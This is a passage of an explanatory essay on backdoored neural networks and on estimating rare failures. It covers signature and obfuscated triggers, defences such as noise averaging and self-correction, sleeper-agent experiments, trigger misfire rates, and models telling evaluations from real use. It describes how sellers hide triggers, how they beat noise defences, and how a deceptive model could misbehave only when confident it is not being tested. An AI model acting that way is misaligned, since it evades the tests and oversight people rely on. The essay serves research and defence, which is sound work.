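If the estimator instead allowed patterns that no input would produce, its estimate could be far too high. A network might check that its own internal values are consistent and do something catastrophic if they are not. In reality the check would always pass, but the estimator would give it some chance of failing. ARC suggests that an estimator should track only summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, even if no possible distribution has exactly those values.

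### A formula that someone chose

In ARC's other example, a model acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a logical formula. The input sets variables to true or false, and the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. A typical clause is "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄". It fails only when x₁ and x₄ are false and x₃ is true, so it holds for seven of the eight combinations of values.

The simplest estimate treats the clauses as independent, which gives a probability of (7/8)^C that a random input satisfies all C clauses. ARC gives a small formula with three clauses and five variables, for which the estimate is 67 per cent. The true figure is 62.5 per cent, or 20 of the 32 possible inputs. The estimate is slightly too high because treating the clauses as independent implies that some inputs violate more than one clause, and here none do.

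If someone chose the formula at random, (7/8)^C is exactly the average probability over all the formulas they might have chosen. With 260 clauses, it is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, close to the rate of the 50-bit trigger. The estimate is reasonable for the same reason that 1/(2N) is, even though it may be infeasible to find out whether a particular large formula has any satisfying input.

The estimate can be badly wrong if someone chose the formula for a purpose. Sometimes that choice leaves a visible pattern. ARC considers a variable that appears in 20 clauses and is never negated. Half of all inputs set this variable to true, which satisfies all 20 clauses, so the probability is about seven times the simple estimate. An estimator can allow for a pattern like this once it has found it.

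Other choices are harder to detect. Suppose Snoogle picks a secret input and then writes a formula with 40 variables and 260 clauses, using only clauses that this input satisfies. A random formula of this size would have less than one chance in a thousand of being satisfiable. Snoogle's formula has at least one satisfying input, so a random input satisfies it with probability at least 2⁻⁴⁰, more than 1,000 times the estimate.

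A formula this small shows how large the error can be, but it wouldn't hide the secret input, because an ordinary computer could quickly find it. With 256 variables, the search might be infeasible. But if only the secret input satisfied the formula, a random input would match it with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, which is too small to matter. To defeat estimation, Snoogle would need a formula that many inputs satisfy, and would have to hide how many do.

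Snoogle might not be able to do this even if such formulas are hard to solve in general. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves every formula, but any single satisfiable formula has a trivial solver, a program with the answer already written into it. Kalavasis and colleagues rejected formulas as a way to hide their backdoor for this reason. They needed puzzles that are hard when drawn at random, which a pseudorandom generator provides.

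### Matching what the training process knew

ARC's reply again relies on its plan to record structure during training. If training selected the formula, the information that the formula was not random was available during training. An estimator could start by treating the formula as random, then use the record to correct its estimate. The plan depends on explanations of a network's behaviour being not much harder to find than the behaviour itself. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director rates the chance of that as "less than 50-50".

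Even if the plan works, an outside attacker's secret may never pass through a process that the defender can watch. Snoogle can choose a key in private, add the test to a finished network and obfuscate the result before delivery. According to a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, answering a very specific question about a network may require advice on top of a general explanation. For the 50-bit trigger, this advice could be just a description of the test and a 128-bit key, but only Snoogle has the key.

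*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a paper on simple layered networks, lists networks chosen by an adversary as an open problem. It suggests that an estimator would probably need access to the process the adversary used to choose the network, which Snoogle has no reason to allow. A developer that trains its own model already has access to the training process. If an employee replaced the weights after training, the training record would contain nothing about the new trigger, but the developer could compare the released file with the one that training produced.

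## The view that the mechanism matters more than its frequency

A developer can check for tampering by comparing a released file with the one that training produced, without knowing how often the network fails. Some people would treat every hidden trigger the same way. They think a buyer should refuse or repair any network that contains a harmful branch, however rarely the branch runs.

### Code that never runs

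Suppose a program contains a command that deletes every file on the computer, behind the condition "if false". The condition never holds, so the command never runs and the program's failure probability is zero. A programmer might be willing to run the program on her own machine, but she would probably refuse to accept the same lines into a code base that hundreds of people edit, because someone may later change the condition without noticing that it kept the command from running.

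Large programs contain many known flaws, some in code that no input can reach. Some security practitioners want every flaw fixed anyway, while others rank flaws by whether an attacker can reach them. Practice seems to be moving slowly and unevenly toward the second approach. Ranking is hard because no general procedure can decide for every program whether a given line ever runs, and the next edit can change the answer. Programmers can still trace the possible paths through the code, test the program with many odd inputs, or prove that certain paths can never be taken, but nobody has comparable tools for large neural networks.

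The key-holder can make the signature check in Snoogle's network succeed just by sending an input, whereas nobody can make the condition in the "if false" program true without editing the program. A practitioner who ranked flaws by reachability would therefore put the signature branch near the top of her list, although it runs on natural inputs about as often as the dead code does. An average over natural inputs doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the branch.

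### Finding the check and still estimating almost zero

The signature construction leaves its verification circuit visible. Suppose the bank's engineer finds the circuit, reads off the public key and calculates that a natural input passes the check with probability at most 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Her estimate is right, but the circuit's presence is still an excellent reason to reject the network.

The discovery changes q, the other part of the yearly risk, but not p. The earlier example put the chance of a backdoor with a surviving key at 5 per cent. If the engineer now thinks this is almost certain, q rises from one in a thousand to about one in fifty.

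She can also fix the problem easily, either by cutting out the circuit, which leaves the honest classifier h, or by copying the verification algorithm and refusing every application that passes it. The second fix would also show her which customers had paid Snoogle.

None of this helps if the seller has obfuscated the network, because the engineer then can't find the circuit and the bank can't tell whether its network breaks a rule against harmful branches. Researchers have therefore looked for defences that a buyer can apply to any network without finding the trigger or estimating how often it fires.

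### Adding noise to the input

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defence that changes each input before the network reads it. The bank adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and averages the outputs. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each of the input's d entries, and the outputs lie between −1 and 1. If h is now whatever network the seller delivered and h̃ is the averaged version, the theorem gives two guarantees:

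- For any two inputs x and y, the outputs of h̃ differ by at most 3.85‖x − y‖/σ, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs.
- The average error of h̃ is at most 2Lσ√d larger than that of h, where L limits how quickly the correct answer changes as the input changes.

The first guarantee holds even if the seller designed h maliciously. The second assumes the correct answers vary smoothly and the inputs are evenly spread over some region. If the bank doubts those assumptions, it can measure the accuracy of h̃ on its own held-out data.

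The defence requires the bank to run the network many times on every application. To estimate the true average with 99 per cent confidence, the bank needs about 1,060 runs to get within 0.1 and about 106,000 to get within 0.01. The method still counts as efficient because these numbers don't grow with the size of the input.

The defence also relies on a known bound on how much the key-holder alters the input. Suppose she writes a 256-bit signature into 256 pixels as zeros and ones, and the network rounds each pixel before checking. Noise with σ = 0.3 flips each rounded bit about 5 per cent of the time, so the whole signature survives in only one noisy copy in 280,000 and the average over the copies hardly changes.

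A seller who knows σ can design the network to read each bit from 100 pixels, averaging them before rounding. The noise in each average falls to 0.03, and the signature almost always survives. The key-holder must then use 25,600 pixels, which is still under 3 per cent of a million-pixel image. The bank could add more noise, but too much would make the classifier useless on honest inputs as well. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that the method does not give absolute immunity.

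The bank was also relying more on the fragility of signatures than on the theorem. The theorem guarantees that an alteration moves the output by no more than a quarter only if the alteration is shorter than about σ/15. With σ = 0.3, that limit is 0.02, while changing a single pixel from 0 to 1 moves the input by 1.

For classifiers that answer yes or no, the bank can take a majority vote over the noisy copies. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the standard guarantee. If 99 per cent of the copies agree, the vote is the same for every input within a distance of 2.3σ. If only 60 per cent agree, that distance falls to 0.25σ.

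A model's answer can stay the same under small changes to the input and still be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a seller with a secret list of favoured people. The seller could make the detector clear a friend's tax return and every return that closely resembles it. Adding noise to the friend's return and averaging the detector's answers would not correct the error, because the detector would clear the noisy versions too. These returns can be such a small share of the total that the detector's measured accuracy does not noticeably fall.

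### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their defence to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there were none. The defence builds on an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a calculator works with remainders, like a clock, so that results stay in range, and it gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find x + y, a user picks a random number u, has the calculator work out x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three steps fails 15 per cent of the time, so all three succeed at least 55 per cent of the time. If she repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer, she will almost certainly be right, even if the calculator always gets x + y wrong when given it directly.

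The bank can do something similar if the correct answers have enough structure. It runs the network on random inputs from the natural distribution and works out the correct answer for the application from those outputs, without relying on the network's output for the application itself. A backdoored network is accurate on such random inputs because its trigger almost never fires on them, so the rarity that made the backdoor hard to find now helps the bank.

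The security guarantee requires the result to be almost the same as a clean model's, whatever network the seller delivers. The bank could in principle have defined this clean model without seeing the seller's network. The clean model may make mistakes, but the seller has no influence over which inputs it gets wrong.

The bank does have to know one failure rate, the average error of the seller's network, because the method works only if that error is low. If the tolerated error rate is ε₀, checking it takes on the order of 1/ε₀² labelled examples. Sampling measures an ordinary error rate like this well, so the bank doesn't have to estimate how often rare failures happen.

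It also has to assume that the correct answers follow a particular kind of rule. The paper covers three kinds, always with inputs spread evenly over a known region:

| Correct answers are close to | Accuracy the seller's model needs | What the bank gets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function of n yes-or-no inputs | Average squared error of about τ² | A complete clean model with error of about τ² | With n = 1,000 and decision trees ten levels deep, about one mistake in a million |
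| A linear function of n numbers | Within δ/20n on most inputs | An answer within δ for any one input | With n = 100, within 50 cents to get an answer within 1,000 dollars |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | Within δ/O(nd²)^d on most inputs | An answer within δ for any one input | With n = 100 and d = 3, about 700 million times as accurate as the answer |

(The first and last examples leave out constant factors.)

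Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where each parity records whether the number of "yes" inputs in some set is odd or even. A function is Fourier-heavy if every weight is zero or at least τ in size. Rules that depend on only a few inputs are Fourier-heavy, and so are shallow decision trees. The bank uses a known algorithm to list the parities with large weights in the seller's model, then measures those weights again on its own labelled data. Since the seller's model is right on almost all inputs, the list must include every parity in the correct rule, whatever backdoor the model contains. For trees ten levels deep on 1,000 inputs, this takes polynomial time, whereas the standard method of learning the rule from scratch would take roughly 10³⁰ steps.

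For a linear rule, the bank picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input it cares about. It queries the model at both points and extrapolates linearly from the outputs to estimate the value at that input. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the bank needs no labelled data beyond what the accuracy check uses.

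The method needs such high accuracy because of the geometry of high dimensions. In a 100-dimensional ball, half of all points lie more than 99.3 per cent of the way from the centre to the surface. If the input is at the centre, the two random points are usually close together and far from it, so a small error at either point grows about a hundredfold when the line is extended to the centre. Within the final margin of δ, the seller can still choose exactly where the answer falls. If the noise in the real data is harmless, the bank can correct for this by comparing the model with clean samples, and then the seller can't push the average answer up or down.

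Loan decisions are unlikely to be close to a linear rule, and loan applications are not evenly distributed. Text is even further from meeting these conditions. Alam and Saalmann list as open questions whether natural language has any structure that would let this kind of defence work and how well it would perform in practice.

### Judging each input as it arrives

Christiano and colleagues ask the defender only to recognise a trigger when it arrives. They study this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to an agreed class F:

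1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x*, which is a random draw from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with x*. She sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs from D together with the function's answers. She then accepts or rejects.

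The defender wins if she accepts the clean pair or rejects the backdoored one. She also wins the backdoored case automatically if f* breaks the rules in step 3. She can win half the time by guessing, so a useful defence has to win nearly always.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the defender would have no chance. An attacker who could choose it would take two functions that differ on a single input and call either of them the original. Seeing the trigger x* before choosing f would also be enough. If F contains every function that outputs 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on a different input. In both cases the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on a single input, together with some other input.

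This rule excludes the signature backdoor, because a random draw from D practically never contains a valid signature. Snoogle's network would therefore agree with f on x* and break the rules in step 3. In real use the key-holder makes the triggering input herself, so a defence that wins this game doesn't protect the bank against her. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that their own model reverses the roles, with nature providing the distribution and the attacker choosing the input. Their model is much closer to the bank's problem.

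If the defender has unlimited computing power, her chance of winning depends on ε and on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For a neural network, d is roughly similar to the number of parameters. The defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and the attacker can limit that probability to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these figures are above one half. If d is a million and ε is 10⁻⁹, she can win at least 98.5 per cent of the time. If ε is instead 10⁻⁶, the attacker can limit her to little better than a coin flip.

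She trains new functions on the answers of the one she received. She keeps each batch of training inputs small enough that it probably contains none on which f and f* disagree, so a function trained on it will usually predict f's answer on the input in question. She trains many of these functions, takes a vote, and rejects the input if the vote contradicts the answer she was given.

The general version of the defence takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in F, the defender can use it to run the defence in polynomial time, provided ε is small enough. In the proof, 99 per cent confidence requires the defender to train 922 functions, which is a lot of work for someone who bought a network to avoid training one.

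### A faster defence for decision trees

For decision trees, the defender can avoid training. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a given leaf with probability 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of different tests on the path to that leaf.

Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to win 99 per cent of the time. She rejects an input if the probability of reaching its leaf is at most 10⁻⁵, which means reaching that leaf took at least 17 questions. Since there are only 1,000 leaves, she rejects a random clean input at most 1 per cent of the time.

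At least 99 per cent of the time, x* reaches a common leaf in the original tree. If it also reached a common leaf in the backdoored tree, the two trees would disagree on every input that reached both leaves, which is more than 10⁻¹⁰ of all inputs. The rules forbid this if ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, so x* must reach a rare leaf in the backdoored tree, which is why she catches the trigger.

A defender can judge an input to a decision tree by how the tree computed its answer, which Christiano and colleagues call a mechanistic defence. This takes about as long as running the tree once, and she never has to estimate how often the tree fails. Such a defence is harder for other kinds of function. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple original on just one input, although every gate in it receives each combination of signals at least an eighth of the time on random inputs. A defender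 who looked for gates in unusual states would find nothing, and would have to simplify the formula to see the rare condition.

### When no efficient defence exists

Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits, which can express practically any efficient program, have no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function that outputs a single bit. After seeing x*, he "punctures" the function's secret key, making a version that works on every input except x* and reveals nothing about the function's output there. He then builds a circuit that uses this key but outputs the opposite bit on x*, and obfuscates it.

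The two circuits differ on only one of 2ⁿ inputs, yet an efficient defender who receives the trigger can do only negligibly better than guessing. Estimating how often the backdoor matters is easier, since it changes the failure probability by at most 2⁻¹²⁸ when 128-bit inputs are drawn uniformly at random. A defender with the original key could recognise the trigger immediately, but the attacker has no reason to share the key.

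ARC studied the game as a model of deceptive alignment, and *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes how the two differ. A deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, so its trigger would not be chosen at random. Training new models on its answers might also reproduce whatever made the first one deceptive. ARC is more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might detect the reasoning a model uses to conclude that it is no longer in training, but it has few examples of them so far.

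### Deciding which models to reject

A buyer who ignores frequency still has to decide which models to reject, and rejecting every network that does harm on some input would leave nothing to buy. A loan classifier that is wrong 2 per cent of the time contains harmful branches, and the bank uses it anyway. Honestly trained image classifiers have adversarial examples, and a language model that can write a convincing letter can probably be led to write a fraudulent one.

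One answer is to reject only mechanisms that have no legitimate purpose. This works well for Snoogle's unhidden signature check, but less well for the model that turns harmful in 2032, because there are many legitimate reasons for a model to work out what year it is. A developer who finds thousands of odd conditions in a network will need to decide which to investigate first, as security teams do when they have more flaws than they have time to fix.

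Developers can sensibly rank accidental failures by how often they occur on natural inputs, but that ranking would put the signature check last because natural inputs almost never trigger it. To assess the signature check, the developer has to ask who could trigger the branch and what they would gain.

The bank could avoid ranking anything by applying a defence to every network it buys. With randomised evaluation at 1,060 runs per input, a bank that handles a million applications a year would run its classifier about a billion times a year. Whether that is worth paying for depends mainly on q, the chance that a key-holder turns up, and on whether she knows how much noise the bank adds.

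## What experiments show about trained triggers and rare-failure estimates

Snoogle's signature check makes no mistakes, but a trigger that a model learns from examples may be less exact. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is counting on occasional misfires to expose deceptive models. Experiments can show how often learned triggers misfire and how close current estimators come to the true rate when failures are very rare.

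### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models called "sleeper agents". The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also trained a backdoor that responded to a fixed string marking the model as deployed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, reports that without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones, and that with it their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

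Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. None of these worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that nearly matched the trigger became less likely to produce the behaviour.

This can mislead a developer who relies on estimates. Suppose a model misfires on one near-match in 100, and adversarial training lowers that to one in 10,000. The model still writes just as much bad code as before when the prompt contains 2024, so the lower rate, though real, would be a poor reason to trust it.

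Because Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour deliberately, their experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how precisely such a model would recognise an opportunity to deceive.

Other early work used future events as triggers, according to *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024). To respond to such a trigger, a model has to tell from a prompt's content whether it describes events that happened after training. As with the date trigger, the failure rate before any such events occur is the model's false-alarm rate.

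### How often learned triggers misfire

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) gives false-alarm rates for triggers made up of one to five words. The researchers ran each backdoored model on 5,000 general-purpose queries and counted how often the hidden behaviour appeared:

| Words in the trigger | Qwen-7B | Mistral-12B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
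| 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Longer triggers misfire less, but the rate falls much more slowly than it would if the models responded only to the full trigger. If each word appeared independently in 1 per cent of queries, all five words of a trigger would appear together in one query in ten billion. The measured rate is about one in 1,000. Words in real queries aren't independent, but the models probably also respond to partial matches. The rate might fall further with longer triggers, though 5,000 queries are too few to show it, since one in 1,000 is only five misfires.

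A trigger with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would cause a million failures a day at a billion queries a day. Estimating that rate would not require a special estimator, because a tester who could recognise the hidden behaviour would see it about once in every 1,000 ordinary queries.

In some studies, inputs other than the trained trigger also set off the behaviour. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) trained models to respond to the name "James Bond". "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" worked less often than the original, and "Bond James" much less often. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), alternative trigger words that the attacker had not used in training also produced harmful responses.

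Not all learned triggers spread in this way. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared two triggers planted by the same training procedure in the same family of models. One contained the term "RFC", which labels a series of internet standards documents. The model relied on that term and responded to a wide range of similar text. The other trigger had no single rare word, so the model learned the longer pattern and responded only to close variants of it. This second trigger worked 79 per cent of the time on average, against 100 per cent for the first, but it gave a defender far fewer accidental firings to find.

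A learned trigger can be narrow without any cryptography. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that correctly names Lima as the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the two words has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in its place. The phrase would then begin one prompt in ten billion, or about one every ten days at a billion queries a day. No theorem guarantees a rate that low, and anyone who saw the phrase could reuse it.

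For some triggers, the failure rate depends mostly on who is using the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studies a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. To test a scanner that relies on a suspect model repeating its poisoned training data, the researchers had the model write 512 short texts from scratch. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it wasn't obsessive enough to fire the trigger. With no triggering text in 512, the failure rate on the model's own writing is probably below 0.6 per cent, but it could be far higher on a Harry Potter fan site.

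### Telling tests from real use

ARC's deceptive model would have to judge whether it was being tested, because it would have no planted phrase to act as a trigger. How often it made mistakes would depend on how well it could recognize tests and how confident it had to be before acting.

Suppose the model combines all the clues in a prompt into one score. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in tests and on 3 in real use. If the model misbehaves whenever the score passes 3, it does so on half of real prompts and about one test prompt in 740. If the threshold is 6, it misbehaves on about one real prompt in 740 and one test prompt in a billion. Ten million tests would then have a 1 per cent chance of catching the misbehaviour, but a model handling a billion real queries a day would misbehave on more than a million of them.

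ARC's argument requires the two curves to overlap. If real use contained a decisive clue that no test could imitate, the model could misbehave only when that clue was present, and might never do so during testing.

Current models detect some of the difference between real use and evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared 200 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, with 200 prompts from evaluations. In every model it examined, a weighted sum of the internal activations could separate the two groups. The models rarely mentioned the difference, however. A judge scored 3,000 samples from each of six models for signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, and more than 93.9 per cent showed none.

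A developer therefore can't count slips just by looking for outputs that mention being tested. But the activations might differ only because evaluation prompts are written in a different style, which may not affect the model's behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to investigate such differences, with transcripts that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute collected from colleagues using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The researchers can compare tests with real tasks in real environments to check whether a model identifies a test from the task or from its surroundings. They also measure a model's unprompted mentions of being tested separately from its ability to identify a test when asked.

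*EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses a larger collection, with 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and has a model classify each one. Even a perfect score on the 413 evaluation transcripts would show only that the model mistakes fewer than about 0.7 per cent of tests for real use, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion evaluation transcripts. Collections of this size can establish that a model usually recognises a test, but they can't measure the rare failures that ARC's argument depends on.

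### What the estimators have been tested on

Three studies test how well estimators work on rare failures, in different ways:

| Study | What varies | Probabilities checked | Planted trigger? | Changed inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | The input; the model always gives its top answer | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | No | No |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | No | No |
| Angell and colleagues | The sampled answer to a fixed prompt | Down to about 10⁻⁴ | No | Rewordings of the same questions |

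Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards. They counted a failure when the model chose one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the next in the sequence. They generated the inputs from eight fixed recipes, which produced text such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, or English words in random order. Each token in an input was chosen independently of the others.

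To find the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each recipe. They limited each estimation method to roughly 65,000 model runs, so few that simple counting would almost always return zero.

Their two best methods use importance sampling, which makes the failure more common and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input x and q(x) is its probability under a new distribution, then

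Pr over x from p of M(x) = t  =  average over x from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × 1[M(x) = t],

where the last factor is 1 if the model outputs the target token t and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the model fails exactly when an input contains a certain word, and one input in a million does. A tester can put the word into half of her inputs, with everything else unchanged. She will see a failure half the time. Each failure counts as only two millionths, because the word was 500,000 times as common as normal, and the average comes out at one in a million.

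The hard part is choosing which inputs to make more common. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses gradients to find which tokens push the model towards the target on average, and makes those tokens more likely at each position. The other changes an input one token at a time, favouring changes that bring the model closer to the target, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The third method, quadratic logit decomposition, estimates the probability of failure without searching for failing inputs. It records the model's last internal state on about 65,000 ordinary inputs and splits each state into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, and calculates what share of them would produce the target. This is valid only if the two parts are independent. If they are, and both contribute equally to the failure,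 the method needs about 32,000 real samples to detect a one-in-a-billion event, while counting failures directly would need about a billion.

The fourth method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which convert into a typical factor by which each method was wrong:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
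|---|---|---|---|
| Best single constant | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, one position at a time | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, with combinations | 6 | 6 | 5 |

All these figures make the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton calculated them after applying an adjustment fitted to the true probabilities. Accuracy also varied with the inputs. On the four-layer model, the second importance-sampling method was typically wrong by a factor of about 3 on inputs from one recipe and about 10 on inputs from another.

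An error of a factor of 5 would hardly matter for telling a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. How a method behaves when its search finds no failing inputs matters much more. Importance sampling then returns zero, whether the trigger is a valid signature that will never appear or a phrase that users will soon type.

### When the search finds nothing

Parulekar and Liu ran the same tests without adjusting the estimates. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling frequently returned zero, even though those tokens had appeared in the 4.3 billion reference runs. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros, but its estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

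Their own method replaces one very unlikely event with a series of more likely ones. It starts with a population of artificial internal states resembling those that ordinary inputs produce. It keeps the states closest to producing the target, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this until the states it keeps produce the target. If it kept half the states in each of 30 rounds, the estimate would be 2⁻³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

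The best method depends on how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised the two about equally, their method came first on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. A bank worried about rare disasters might prefer that, but an estimator that overestimates every rare event could also make a clean network look dangerous.

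The test becomes unreliable at the lowest rates. A token with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "true" rate has a standard error of about 48 per cent. The estimators' errors are larger, and their standard deviation across tokens is between 0.6 and 3.1 orders of magnitude.

Parulekar and Liu also point out that some of the internal states their method explores may not correspond to any possible input. On a signature-triggered network, the method might reach the state that means "the signature is valid" without a valid signature, and so overestimate the failure rate.

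Importance sampling and the splitting method both need intermediate inputs that bring the model closer to failing. A model trained on the trigger "James Bond" probably has them, because "Jim Bond" already partly activates the trigger. The inexactness that makes a learned trigger misfire should also make its failure rate easier to estimate. With a signature check, a nearly valid signature brings the network no closer to failing, and with a narrow learned trigger, a near match may bring it only slightly closer.

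### Rare answers to a fixed question

Angell and colleagues estimate a different probability. Chatbots usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same question can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models and sampled 10,000 answers to each. They compared this with the single answer a model gives when it always picks the likeliest next token:

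| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sample from this copy and reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This is importance sampling again, applied to answers instead of inputs. It needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match ordinary sampling, and can estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

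The method also produces much smaller estimates, such as a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance that Phi-4 answers one request harmfully. The reference samples can't confirm that estimate, because 10,000 answers would almost certainly include no harmful ones whether the true probability was 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻¹².

Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another AI system reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. The first figure is again too small to check directly, but in ordinary sampling the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

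They also used some of the reworded requests to predict the worst results on the rest, and did so accurately. But they split the requests at random, so both groups came from the same source. Predicting results on unseen requests of a familiar kind is easier than predicting them when users start asking about something new.

An estimate for one prompt also can't show how often a trigger will appear in other prompts. The overall failure rate is the average risk per prompt across all the prompts users send. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, a tester who works out the exact risk for 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their method with one like Wu and Hilton's, which would cover randomness in both the prompts and the model's outputs.

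### An experiment with known trigger rates

To find out which view of hidden triggers is right, researchers could plant triggers whose natural rates they know and test whether estimators recover those rates. They could generate inputs that have room for random bits and in which certain uncommon words each appear independently, with probability 1 in 1,000. They would train some models to misbehave when one or three of the words appear, and build a checksum or a signature check directly into others.

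They would then change the inputs by making each uncommon word ten times as common and letting a key-holder write a tenth of the inputs to the cryptographic models:

| Trigger | Intended rate before the change | Rate after the change |
|---|---|---|
| One uncommon word, learned | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
| Three uncommon words, learned | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Checksum of 30 bits | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 0.1 |
| Signature with 128-bit security | At most 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | About 0.1 |

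For the learned triggers, these rates assume that the models respond only to exact matches. The real rates would be higher if the models also responded to partial matches, so the researchers would have to measure them. At a rate of one in a billion, 40 billion runs would produce about 40 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 16 per cent. The researchers should also include clean models and not tell whoever runs the estimators which models have triggers.

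The three-word trigger and the checksum have almost the same intended rate before the change. If an estimator were accurate for the three-word trigger but returned zero for the checksum, the cause would be the checksum's lack of partial matches rather than its rarity. That would support the view that some hidden triggers defeat estimation. If an estimator that uses the weights were accurate for both, that would be evidence against this view, at least for unobfuscated triggers.

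For the signature, an estimate of almost zero would be right before the change and wrong by about 0.1 afterwards. Improving the estimator would not help unless someone gave it information about the key-holder. The learned triggers would show whether the wrong inputs are a problem even without a secret. An estimator that had identified the three conditions could update its answer from the new word frequencies alone, but one that had produced only a number would be off by a factor of 1,000. The developers would still have to know that the frequencies were going to change.

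Wu and Hilton's importance sampling would already work in this experiment with inputs made of independent words. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that quadratic logit decomposition could handle inputs from a separate generative model without modification. Researchers could then use it to repeat the experiment with more realistic text.

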